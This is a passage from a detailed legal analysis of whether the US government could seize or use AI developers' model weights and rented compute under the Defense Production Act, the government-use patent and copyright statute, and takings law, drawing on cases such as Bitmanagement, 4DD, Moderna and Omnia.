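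Even the wider definition does not fit weights neatly. The current wording covers technical information that is ancillary to the use of some item, as a repair manual is to a truck. Serving software and documentation would be ancillary to a model, but the model itself is what the customer is buying. The government would therefore have to call the model a "product" or an "item of supply", which is plausible, but no court has decided the question. The original 1950 wording would have suited the government better because it listed "technical information" and "processes" as materials in their own right.

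The 1950 act also let the President requisition equipment, along with the materials needed to make, service or operate it, if the need was urgent and he had tried every other way of getting them on fair terms. Until Congress let this power lapse in 1953, a President could at least argue that it covered technical information needed to run a piece of equipment. The surviving powers let the President put government orders first and direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. Section 18 still allows seizure, but it lacks the definition in the 1950 act that supported the argument for taking technical information.

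Some more recent laws deal with information directly. The federal rules on search warrants define "property" to include information, and allow agents either to seize storage media or to copy what is on them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, order the surprise seizure of "property necessary to prevent the propagation or dissemination of the trade secret". In practice that means laptops and drives, so even in a statute about trade secrets, Congress had officers seize objects to stop information from spreading. Laws passed decades later are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1948, but they show that drafters who want to cover information tend to use the word "information".

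Trade secrets are the hardest to seize because nobody can take one away from a person who knows it. If an agency learns a training method, the developer still knows it, and the method remains a trade secret as long as the agency keeps it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property that the government has to pay for, but a duty to pay does not give the President statutory power to take it.

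### Telling the officers to hand over the files

Many people would say it doesn't matter whether weights are articles, because a government that has taken over the company can tell its officers to hand over the files. The coal seizure of 1943 gives this view some support, since company officials took the government's instructions. An agency operating a data centre could presumably tell the engineers there to log in, decrypt the weights and run them. On this view, the weights are part of the facility, like the drawings and recipes in a factory's filing cabinets.

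This argument is better than claiming that a file is an "article", and it may well succeed for weights stored in the seized building. But the agency could use those weights only to fill a valid order, which again would probably cover servers carrying the model and not an online service.

The argument is much weaker for files kept somewhere else. Section 18 gives the government possession of facilities, not companies. An officer who fetches weights from a server in another state is acting for the company as a whole, which the government has not taken over. Truman likewise took over the steel mills but not the companies that owned them. The agency could also seize the other building if the developer owned it, but it could not use its possession of one building to control everything the company has.

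Copying the weights out of the building raises a different problem. The government has to return the building, but an agency that had copied the weights to its own data centre would still have them afterwards. That looks like more than temporary use of the developer's property. The copying might also infringe copyright, if copyright protects weights, which is unsettled. The agency could promise to delete its copy, but the developer would have no sure way of checking.

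The felony in section 18 does not cover an officer who refuses instructions after the seizure. An agency could dismiss him, as the Army dismissed Montgomery Ward's manager at Royal Oak, or ask a judge for an injunction and have him jailed for contempt if he disobeyed it. Dismissal would achieve little if the decryption system required approval from two people and he was one of them.

Possession of the building adds less than one might expect when the government has ordered a drive with the weights on it. If a court would uphold the order, refusing it is already a crime, and the government may get the drive without seizing anything. If a court would not uphold the order, the seizure fails as well.

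The government might look for authority outside section 18, such as the All Writs Act, a law of 1789 that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In February 2016 the FBI used it to obtain an order requiring Apple to write software that would help agents get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the request after it found another way in. In the same month a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to give the government a similar order in a drugs case, partly because Congress had considered legislating on the subject and had not done so. No higher court settled the matter. A judge might be more willing to order a company to hand over an existing file, since that is less work than writing new software. Retraining a model to remove its refusals, as in jhallard's scenario, would require a good deal more work than the FBI wanted from Apple.

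A court looking for implied powers would also have to consider that Congress once let the President requisition materials, which it defined to include technical information, and then let that power expire. Justice Jackson reasoned similarly about the seizure of the steel mills.

None of these routes would stop the developer from using its own copies. Section 18 does not let the government order a company to delete files it holds elsewhere or to stop selling access to a model. To do that, the government would have to use laws on secret information, which restrict what people may do with information regardless of who has the drive it is stored on.

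## Government use of patents and copyrights under 28 U.S.C. § 1498

A developer whose weights an agency had copied would probably want a court to order the agency to stop using them, but it could not get that order by relying on its patents or copyrights. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, an owner whose patent or copyright the government uses without permission can only sue for payment afterwards. The section works much like a compulsory licence, although Congress did not word it as a grant of power. It applies even if there is no emergency and the President has not ordered the company to do anything or taken possession of anything.

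A use under the section goes like this:

1. An agency, or a company working for it, uses a patented invention or copies a copyrighted work without a licence.
2. The owner sues the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government and sits without a jury. The owner cannot obtain an injunction, so the use can continue during the case.
3. The owner proves that the government's use infringed its patent or copyright.
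4. The judge decides the "reasonable and entire compensation", which usually means the price of a licence the two sides would have agreed on.
5. The government pays, and can carry on as long as it pays for further use.

Before 1910, a patent owner could not sue the United States for infringement unless the government had implicitly agreed to pay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) recounts that Congress removed this restriction in 1910, and that the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that a patent owner could still sue a shipbuilder making destroyers for the Navy. Congress responded the same year by making the government liable for its contractors' work as well. It added copyrights in 1960, new botanical plant varieties in 1970 and computer chip layouts in 1988, but has never added trade secrets.

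### What the owner has to show, and whom it can sue

Subsection (a) applies when someone uses or manufactures an invention covered by a United States patent "by or for the United States" without a licence or other lawful right. Only individual inventors, non-profit organisations and businesses with no more than 500 employees can claim their legal costs, so a company as large as Anthropic would have to pay its own lawyers.

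Subsection (b) covers copyright infringement by the government, by a corporation it owns or controls, or by a contractor. The copyright owner has three years to sue, not counting time an agency spends considering a written claim. The owner can recover at least the minimum damages in the Copyright Act, normally $750 for each work.

Under both subsections, a contractor is protected from infringement liability if it was working for the government with the government's "authorization or consent", and the owner must sue the United States instead. For patents, consent often comes from a standard clause in federal contracts, one version of which covers "all use and manufacture of any invention" in the course of the work. That clause does not mention copyrights, so a contractor in a copyright case must find consent elsewhere, perhaps in the instructions it received. Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government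 Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit applied the rule in February 2026 to AeroVironment, which two patent owners had sued over the small Mars helicopter it developed for NASA.

An agency could use the same rule to have one company build a model with another's patented methods. Google could not use its transformer patent to block the work, though it could claim payment. The rule might also help a developer. If an agency commissioned a model and consented to the copying of books to train it, the authors would have to claim against the United States rather than the developer. But the training would have to be "for the Government", and the meaning of those words is now disputed in the courts.

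### Vaccines for the public

In August 2020 the Army agreed to buy up to 500 million doses of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, and it eventually paid about $8.2 billion for slightly more. Arbutus and Genevant, which hold patents on the tiny fat particles that carry such vaccines into cells, sued Moderna for infringement. Moderna argued that they should have sued the United States instead. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2026) allowed this defence only for the roughly six million doses that went directly to federal employees. Judge Joshua Wolson accepted that the Army had consented to any infringement. But he read "for the Government" to require that the government itself be the intended recipient, and the other 494 million doses were for the public. IPWatchdog's *Judge Wolson Issues Key Summary Judgment Ruling on Eve of Trial* (2026) describes this as a distinction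 between benefit to the government and benefit to patients.

Moderna then agreed to pay $950 million, and up to $1.3 billion more if it loses its appeal on this point, according to Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026). The Justice Department, which sides with Moderna, argues that anything the government buys under a contract with a consent clause is for the government, whoever ends up using it, and that Wolson's reading would expose contractors to injunctions and raise their prices. The Hudson Institute has published an opposing brief signed by former judges and others, who say the contract distinguished doses for the government from doses for the "US population".

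The Justice Department's reading seems better, since governments buy many things to give away, and Congress amended the law in 1918 to free contractors from this sort of suit. When the Federal Circuit heard the appeal on 5 November, one judge repeatedly asked why the vaccine work was not "for the government", according to Schliep's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'* (2026). The court had not ruled by early December.

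If Wolson is right, section 1498 would protect a company that ran a model for Army analysts, but perhaps not one that ran a tax-advice service for the public on an agency's behalf. Neither reading would protect sales of the same model to private customers.

The order in which an owner files suits also matters, because the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim if the owner already has a suit over the same facts pending elsewhere against someone acting for the government. Mondaq's *Warp Speed To Two Forums* describes how mNG Bio, which says Moderna used its patented fluorescent protein in developing the vaccine, sued the United States one day and Moderna the next, which allowed both cases to continue. Arbutus sued Moderna in 2022 but did not sue the United States until March 2026. In July the government asked the court to dismiss much of the later suit because the judgment against Moderna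 was still subject to appeal (Davis 2026, *US Seeks Toss Of Arbutus Patent Suit Over Moderna Vaccine*). A month earlier, it had told the Federal Circuit that Arbutus's proper course was to sue the United States.

### What the section leaves out

Subsection (c) excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. If an agency ran a model on a server at a base in Germany, the developer would have no claim under section 1498 and would have to consider foreign law and courts.

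Where a claim arises is harder to determine when the work crosses borders. In 2006 the Federal Circuit held in *Zoltek v. United States* that the government was not liable for using a patented process unless every step took place in the United States. It abandoned that rule in 2012, reasoning that a patent owner can also object when someone imports a product made abroad by the patented process. The owner of a patented training method might make the same argument about a model that a contractor trained overseas. But in a separate 2003 case, the court had held that information is not a "product" for this purpose, which again raises the question of whether a file is a physical thing.

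Most importantly for AI, section 1498 stops an owner from forbidding a use but does not require the owner to hand over a file, a key or an explanation. This matters little for patents, because an inventor has to publish enough detail for others in the field to use the invention. But developers keep their best weights and source code on their own systems, so section 1498 does not help an agency that cannot obtain them.

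Published weights are different because an agency can download them like anybody else. Meta publishes its Llama models under a licence that ruled out military uses until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for American agencies and their contractors. If an agency had ignored the restriction before then, Meta could at most have claimed money under § 1498.

The Air Force once had to do without the source code for a program that one of its sergeants, Mark Davenport, had written. He managed a database of Air Force staffing and thought its software was inefficient. When the Air Force refused him training, he taught himself to program and wrote something better at home on his own computer. His colleagues liked it, and he set each version to expire so they would download the next one. When his superiors decided they depended on him too much, they asked for the source code. He refused, even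 after they threatened him with a demotion and a pay cut, and transferred his rights to a company, Blueport. The Air Force hired a contractor, whose programmers altered the Air Force's existing machine-readable copies to expire later.

In *Blueport Company, LLC v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit rejected Blueport's claims for copyright infringement and for breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which makes it illegal to bypass a technical lock on a copyrighted work. The copyright claim failed because section 1498(b) excludes claims by government employees who were in a position to influence the government's use of the work, and by anyone who acquires their rights. That exclusion would apply to few AI developers.

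The claim about the digital lock failed because nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave no consent in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, and section 1498(b) covers only infringement, which is a separate wrong from breaking a lock. An agency that broke the encryption on a copy of a model would therefore owe nothing under these laws for doing so, though it might owe money for using the model afterwards.

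Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not fill the gap. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833, that act does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity" or let an owner sue over it. The meaning of "otherwise lawful" is open to some argument, but an agency that learned a training method under a contract or through a valid seizure could rely on those words more easily than one whose staff had taken it without authority. Even if the staff had no authority, the act does not clearly let anyone sue the United States, so the developer would need to find the government's consent to be sued in another law.

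Section 1833 also protects people who confidentially reveal a secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. It could protect a researcher who told a regulator how a model was breaking safety rules, but it would not protect one who handed over the model's weights simply because an agency wanted them.

The owner of a secret still has some protection. A federal employee who discloses a secret without legal authority commits a crime under a different statute. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington let a drug company pursue damages after the Food and Drug Administration put the company's manufacturing secrets on a public website. A developer might also be able to sue for breach of contract or for the taking of its property.

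### Whether weights have a copyright at all

A developer can claim under subsection (b) only if it has a copyright, which it has in its source code but may not have in its weights.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a copyrighted work must have a human author. Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture, naming his computer system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

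No person chooses the numbers in a set of weights. A program adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors, and the engineers cannot predict any of their final values. The engineers do choose the network's design, the data and the training settings, but they mostly choose whatever works best, and copyright does not protect methods or systems. The high cost of a training run does not strengthen the copyright claim. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about a phone book, the Supreme Court held that effort alone is not enough for copyright, which also requires at least a little creativity.

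The developer would answer that Thaler's case was unusual because he claimed no part in making the picture. Copyright has long protected works that people make with machines, such as photographs. Courts also protect object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a compiler writes it. The Copyright Act defines a computer program as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a certain result, and weights arguably fit that definition. The developer might also claim a copyright in its selection and arrangement of training examples, especially in the later stages of training, when staff write examples and principles to shape the model's answers.

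The comparison with object code is weak because a compiler translates something a person wrote, whereas training does not translate the engineers' code into weights. The argument about selecting examples is better, but copyright would probably protect the collection of examples and not the numbers that a program derived from it. Frontier weights are probably outside copyright, though a court could easily decide otherwise.

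If copyright does not cover model weights, an agency that copied them would not be infringing, and the developer could not claim even a licence fee under subsection (b). The developer would still have a claim for any serving software the agency copied with the weights. For the weights, it would have to rely on its contract or trade secret law.

### Two software companies that sued

Even an owner with an undisputed copyright may recover little. Bitmanagement, a German company, sold the Navy a program for viewing three-dimensional images of naval bases. In 2012 they agreed on a licence that let the Navy install the program as widely as it liked, provided no more than 20 people used it at once. The Navy was to enforce the limit with a tracking program called Flexera. From 2013 the Navy installed Bitmanagement's program on more than 429,000 computers, and Flexera failed to limit the number of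 users.

Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and lost at trial. The Federal Circuit reversed in 2021. It agreed that the Navy had an implied licence to make copies, but held that using Flexera was a condition of that licence, so copying without Flexera was infringement.

Bitmanagement wanted $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. USA* (2022), the Court of Federal Claims awarded it $154,400, about 36 cents per copy, plus compensation for the delay. Judge Edward Damich asked what licence the Navy would have bought if the two sides had negotiated in 2013. He decided on 597 more single-user licences at $200, based on the Navy's records of who had used the program, and 100 simultaneous-use licences at $350. The company had little bargaining power because its revenue was falling by about half each year and potential customers were considering a free alternative.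 Damich found the argument about the convenience of having the program available on so many computers attractive, and the company might have won more if it had put a figure on that convenience.

In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (January 2025), the Federal Circuit upheld the award. Judge Leonard Stark wrote that the law does not require payment for every copy, and that courts look at what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. The second point should worry model developers, because a model might be worth a great deal to an agency in a war, but the developer would receive roughly what it would have charged for a licence.

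The sums were much larger in the case of 4DD, whose TETRA software the Defense Department licensed in 2013 to connect military and veterans' health records. The licence covered 64 processor cores and 50 users and allowed one backup copy. The government's contractor made thousands of copies while adapting the software. 4DD could not detect this because TETRA's copy-detection feature was a security risk on the government's network. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026), notes that this left the government to monitor its own copying, which it failed to do.

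When 4DD complained, the government agreed to pay about $1.7 million for 168 extra cores. During the negotiations, an official ordered the deletion of copies at a test centre that the government had not acknowledged. 4DD found out after it sued, and the court ordered roughly $1.1 million in sanctions. In its trial opinion, the Court of Federal Claims described officials who infringed the copyright and "then tried to hide the infringement". It found that the government had exceeded its licence by 290,334 cores and 171,421 users, which would have cost between $3 billion and $5 billion at the listed or agreed prices.

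The court awarded $12,683,065.86, based mostly on a heavily discounted licence for software still in development. (The components listed in the appeal opinion total only about $11.3 million, and the opinion does not explain the difference.) In July 2026 the Federal Circuit approved the use of a hypothetical negotiation instead of the contract prices, but set aside part of the judgment because of two errors (*4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States*, 2026).

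The trial judge had assumed that the negotiators in 2013 would know the government would abandon the project, which nobody could have foreseen. He had also set the award for the extra users at $150,000, the maximum that a private infringer would pay for copying wilfully. Section 1498 has its roots in eminent domain, the government's power to take property and pay for it, so an owner can recover compensation but cannot have the government punished. The trial court must reconsider the amount, which may go up. 4DD has asked the full Federal Circuit to rehear the case, according to Lyskawa's *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* (2026).

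### A model that runs past its licence

Suppose a developer installs a model on a defence agency's classified servers in Virginia. The contract lets 500 people use it for two years to analyse documents, and forbids the agency to use it for choosing military targets or to share it. The agency does all of the following without asking:

| What the agency does | The developer's most likely claim |
|---|---|
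| Copies the model to a second American site | § 1498(b) for the software, and for the weights if they have a copyright; otherwise contract |
| Lets 5,000 people use it | § 1498(b) if the limit is a condition of the licence; otherwise contract |
| Keeps running it after two years | § 1498(b) for copyrighted parts, § 1498(a) if running it uses a patented method, and contract |
| Uses it to choose targets | Contract |
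| Breaks the encryption to change the model | Contract, if the contract forbids it |
| Runs a copy in Germany | Contract |
| Gives the weights to a rival developer | Contract, and possibly the Takings Clause |

Much depends on the licence's wording. If a limit is a condition of the owner's permission, copying beyond it infringes the copyright, whereas breaking a limit that is merely a promise is a breach of contract. Using Flexera was a condition because Bitmanagement would hardly have allowed unlimited free copies without it. A ban on using a model to choose targets has nothing to do with the number of copies, so a court would probably treat it as a promise.

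For a breach of contract, the developer must submit a claim to the agency's contracting officer and can then go to the Court of Federal Claims or a board of contract appeals. Either can award money, but neither would normally order the agency to stop, so the ban on targeting would be hard to enforce. A developer that would not have allowed that use at any price might also struggle to show how much money it had lost.

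A Takings Clause claim would mostly cover what the developer's other claims do not. The Federal Circuit held in *Golden v. United States* (2020) that a patent owner cannot relabel infringement as a taking and must sue under section 1498. Courts also tend to limit a company to its contract remedies where the contract covers the matter. The developer's best takings claim would be over secrets that the agency used or disclosed outside the contract, such as model weights given to a rival.

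Section 1498 would protect the rival against patent and copyright claims if it was working for the government with the government's consent, but not against a claim for misuse of trade secrets. The developer could sue the rival under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and ask for an injunction. The rival would reply that it was only carrying out the government's instructions, and courts sometimes give contractors immunity on that ground.

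The developer would also have to prove what the agency did, which is difficult when the developer cannot see the agency's network. The Navy had usage logs for only two of the three years in dispute, so Damich assumed the missing year was as busy as the busier of the other two. A developer could protect itself by requiring the agency to keep logs and by charging for the amount of text the model processes, as developers already do for most business customers. A judge imagining a negotiation would then have a price and a quantity to work from.

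## Developers that rent their computers

Section 18 lets the President take a facility "of such person", meaning the person who refused or failed to fill the government's order. In 1948 that was hardly a restriction, because a steel company that turned down an order usually owned the mill that could have filled it. If Anthropic refused an order for servers carrying Claude, most of the computers that train and run Claude would belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or SpaceX, which would not have refused the order.

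### Whose facility is it?

"Of such person" could mean owned, leased or operated by that person. Ownership is the strictest reading and probably wrong. The U.S. Code section allows orders to "any person operating" a capable facility, and "such person" refers back to that operator. Congress is unlikely to have let the government place an order with a tenant running a munitions plant but left it unable to seize the plant because someone else owned it. The 1940 forerunner of section 18 also covered people who operated plants without owning them.

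OpenAI's best-known site is in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe, a data-centre builder, developed the buildings with outside investors. Oracle leases them, fills them with Nvidia chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. If Oracle refused a government order, the campus would count as Oracle's facility on the operating reading but not on the ownership reading. It would not count as OpenAI's on either reading.

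An ordinary cloud customer sends instructions over a network to machines that the provider chooses, staffs and replaces. The customer doesn't own, lease or run the data centre, which is no more its facility than a power station is the facility of everyone who buys its electricity.

The government would have a slightly stronger case where one customer uses a whole site. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Amazon has dedicated its Rainier campus to Anthropic's models (Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*). But these sites still do not belong to Anthropic, just as a factory does not belong to a customer that buys its whole output.

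A developer that rents could also argue earlier that it operates no capable facility and so cannot receive a valid order. The government's best answer is that section 18 counts a facility "furnishing" the articles, which might include an office from which the developer ships drives or servers. If that argument succeeds, the developer must fill the order. If it refuses, the facility the President can seize is the office.

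### What the developers have signed

Anthropic owns very little of the computing infrastructure it uses. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

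Anthropic's cloud contracts have grown since the first version of its IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments in the amended version of 2 November. The figures below for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from that article, and the others come from Tom's Hardware, which reviewed the October version.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic can get out |
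|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent for Google-designed chips | After five years | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
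| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Breach or missed deadlines; either side can end most of it if Lambda doesn't secure its site in time |

The Broadcom leases are legally the most interesting because Anthropic is renting equipment rather than buying a service. They are part of a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the plan in its headline as Anthropic setting up its own data centres, which overstates its role. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, other companies will supply the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity.

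The government could argue that a cluster of chips leased to Anthropic, in a building that serves no other customer, is a facility "of" Anthropic. Anthropic would reply that it runs neither the building nor the power supply. The government's argument is reasonable, and much stronger than it would be for ordinary cloud computing. More of this dedicated capacity should become available from 2027, so plant-seizure law may fit Anthropic somewhat better in a few years than it does now.

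OpenAI and its suppliers have announced computing deals worth about $710 billion, though companies do renegotiate such deals. In September 2025 OpenAI valued its Oracle partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. That month CoreWeave, a specialist cloud provider, valued its OpenAI contracts at up to $22.4 billion. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Amazon announced a $38 billion deal with OpenAI that November, and the two companies added $100 billion to it in February 2026. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is mostly paying to use machines that others own.

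### Seizing only the developer

An agency that took possession of Anthropic's offices would have desks, laptops, network equipment and whatever computers were on the premises, but not a data centre. It could give instructions to the staff for as long as they stayed.

The agency might still be able to use the rented computers. Engineers reach them by logging in, and the agency could tell the engineers to carry on as before. Seizures always depended on outside suppliers to some extent, since a seized steel mill still needed ore and coal. Activity on the account would look much the same to Amazon, which might see no reason to interfere.

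Section 18 lets the government take a facility, and a contract with Amazon isn't one. After a seizure, Anthropic would still be Amazon's customer, and its directors would still be in office. If they objected, they could ask Amazon to suspend the account, or have an administrator working from home cancel the passwords of everyone in the seized office, whereas the owner of a seized steel mill could not lock its gates from another city.

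The government would ask a court to forbid interference, as it did against Montgomery Ward, and would argue that the right to "operate" an office includes the accounts the office uses. Anthropic would argue that seizing a building does not let the President run the company. Amazon, with instructions from both sides, would probably wait for the judge to rule. Anthropic's argument seems to fit the words of the statute better, but the judge might well order everyone to keep the systems running until the case is decided.

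Somebody would also have to pay for the rented computers. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sean, or about $107 million a day. An agency that used the account would incur charges in Anthropic's name. If it ran Claude on SpaceX's machines, then from early 2027 SpaceX could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice.

### Weights in one building and keys in another

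The government would need the cloud provider to keep the machines running, accept the agency's people as authorised users, and leave the stored weights in place. If the developer's staff would not cooperate, the provider might also have to copy the weights out. But the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops a cloud provider from giving the government a customer's stored files without the customer's consent or legal process such as a warrant, and a warrant requires evidence of a crime. Lawyers could argue about whether the act protects weights, but few providers would want to risk a court case to find out.

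Encryption may mean that the provider has nothing useful to hand over. Cloud storage usually works like this:

1. Software scrambles the file with a data key, which is a long random number.
2. A second key, the master key, scrambles the data key, and the system stores the scrambled data key next to the file.
3. A server that needs the file asks a key service to unscramble the data key.
4. The key service checks whether the request has permission, and the server can read the file only if it does.

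If the provider controls the master key, it can in principle open the file. In a second arrangement, the key sits in the provider's tamper-resistant hardware and the customer decides who may use it. Providers say their own staff cannot extract such a key, though the provider still runs the equipment. Amazon and Google also let customers keep the master key outside the cloud. The provider's servers must then contact the customer's system each time they need a data key, and the customer can switch that system off.

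If the encryption key is held outside the provider, an agency that seized the provider's building would have weights it could not read. Seizing the developer's office might give the agency control of the key but not the weights. Even with both, it would need people with permission to use the key, and the developer might have spread that permission among employees in several cities.

Weights are easier to obtain while in use, because chips need the unencrypted numbers to calculate. An agency in control of a running server could try to read them from its memory. Some newer Nvidia chips encrypt the data in their memory to stop anyone from doing this, including the data center's operator. Developers do not publish enough about their security to show how much of their computing has this protection.

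### Taking the provider's data centre instead

The obvious alternative is to seize facilities from Amazon or Google. Each operates data centres that it owns, so the words "of such person" cause little trouble. Microsoft is a partial exception because it rents some of its chips from smaller companies. As Sean notes, it told investors in late October that some of that capacity was arriving late. A seizure of Microsoft's facilities might not reach the rented chips.

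But the President can take a provider's data centre only if the provider itself refuses or fails to fill an order. Anthropic's refusal would not let the President take Amazon's data centres. If the government ordered ordinary servers from Amazon, Amazon could supply them and keep its buildings.

The government might instead order servers with Claude installed. Amazon already sells access to Claude through its cloud, but Anthropic owns the weights, so Amazon could say it had no right to put them on a machine for somebody else. The government might still be able to seize Amazon's data centre, because section 18 allows seizure for failing to fill an order as well as for refusing one.

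A judge would probably resist that result. A facility has to be capable of producing the article, and Amazon could argue that a facility isn't capable if its operator cannot lawfully make the copies. The government would answer that section 1498 protects Amazon from a copyright claim, but if Amazon obeyed, it would still have reason to fear a trade secrets suit from Anthropic.

A provider with large government contracts would be unlikely to let a dispute reach the point of seizure. The government might also get the computing without seizure by placing a priority order for cloud services under the Defense Production Act. That would give it chips to run a model on, but it would still have to obtain the model.

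### A tenant in Chicago

The law treats a tenant and a customer very differently when the government takes the building they both depend on. In 1928 General Motors leased a warehouse in Chicago for 20 years and fitted it out to store and distribute car parts. By 1942 the government was renting part of it, and General Motors still occupied about 93,000 square feet. The War Department wanted that space too, so the government went to court to condemn its use for about a year, with a right to renew. General Motors had to clear out its stock and fittings with six years left on its lease.

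In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1945), the government offered to pay what an empty warehouse would fetch on a long lease. Justice Owen Roberts of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that measure. He held that the government owed what a temporary occupier would pay a long-term tenant for the building, and a tenant who had to move out and later move back would ask for more. Moving and storage costs therefore counted as evidence of that price, but General Motors could not claim them separately. It could claim separately for fixtures that the government destroyed or damaged, but it could not recover lost profits.

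The following year the U.S. Supreme Court limited this ruling in *United States v. Petty Motor Co.*, where the government took a building for longer than the time left on its tenants' leases. The tenants would have had to move out eventually, so their compensation did not include moving costs.

A developer that leases a whole data centre for ten years is in much the same position as General Motors. If the government took the building for two years, the developer would be entitled to compensation for its property right, though it would normally still owe its landlord rent. Anthropic's leases of Broadcom chips might get similar treatment, because a seizure would deprive Anthropic of particular equipment it had a right to use. A contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice would be worth much less, because in *Petty Motor* the value of a tenancy with no fixed end depended on the notice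 that state law required.

*General Motors* doesn't extend section 18, however. In that case the government relied on a wartime law, now expired, that let it condemn the temporary use of real property. A surviving statute, 10 U.S.C. § 2663, lets the armed forces condemn the temporary use of land for fortifications, training camps, munitions plants and a few related purposes. A data centre running Claude would be hard to fit into that list.

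### A customer in Pittsburgh

Buying computing from a cloud provider looks more like buying steel than renting a warehouse. In May 1917 the Omnia Commercial Company acquired a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at less than the market price. That October, before Allegheny had delivered any of it, the government requisitioned the company's entire 1918 output of steel plate. It told Allegheny not to fill Omnia's contract and warned that it would take over the whole plant if the company tried.

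Omnia sued for the profit it had lost, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *Omnia Commercial Co., Inc. v. United States* (1923). Justice George Sutherland agreed that a valuable contract was property and that the government had to pay if it took one. But he found that the government had taken only the steel, which made the contract impossible to perform, and wrote that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things". He added that the government's wartime takeovers of railways, mills and shipyards had upset countless private contracts.

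The rule is harsh, but courts still follow it. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave airport security screening to a new federal agency, and a company called Huntleigh lost its screening contracts with airlines. In 2008, the Federal Circuit relied on *Omnia* to deny Huntleigh compensation in *Huntleigh USA Corp. v. United States*.

If the President lawfully seized Amazon's Rainier campus over something Amazon had done, Amazon would receive rent. Anthropic would lose the computing it had arranged to buy there, perhaps in the middle of a training run, and *Omnia* suggests that the government would owe it nothing for that. It would not matter much if officials knew the seizure would hurt Anthropic, because the officials in *Omnia* named Omnia's contract when they told Allegheny not to fill it, and Omnia still lost.

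Anthropic's contract with Amazon would determine whether it still owed the minimum payment. A court would probably excuse Anthropic from paying for computing that Amazon could not supply, but Amazon could offer space elsewhere. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Mint, so it would have its own reasons to keep the company going.

Anthropic's best reply to *Omnia* would be *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided a year later, in 1924. A company was having a ship built, and had supplied plans and paid for part of the work. The government seized the unfinished ship and took over the buyer's position, benefiting from its payments and the low price agreed earlier. The Court held that the government had taken the buyer's contract and had to pay for it. So if an agency took over Anthropic's account with Amazon, at Anthropic's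 prices and using capacity Anthropic had already paid for, it would owe Anthropic money. If it instead took the building from Amazon and told Amazon's customers to go elsewhere, it probably wouldn't, so a careful government lawyer would draft the order that way.

*Omnia* also does not let an agency use the weights it finds in the building without paying for them. The weights are a separate piece of Anthropic's property, and Anthropic could claim compensation for them as trade secrets.

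### The developers compared

| Developer | Who owns most of the compute it uses | Main exceptions | Fit with "of such person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | Some space and capacity rented from others | Good |
| Meta | Meta | A very large campus in Louisiana, held mostly by outside investors, and some cloud contracts | Good for its own sites |
| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX | Financing companies may own some of the chips | Good, if the order goes to the right company |
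| OpenAI | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and other suppliers | Some sites that partners are building for it | Poor |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other suppliers | Chips that it leases directly | Poor, better for the leased chips |

Section 18 fits Google, Meta and xAI much better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google refused a valid order for servers carrying Gemini, the President could take the data centres where Google trains and runs it, along with the machines and the weights stored on them. Google would still have other copies, and the arguments about whether a file is an article would remain, but the statute would work roughly as Congress intended.

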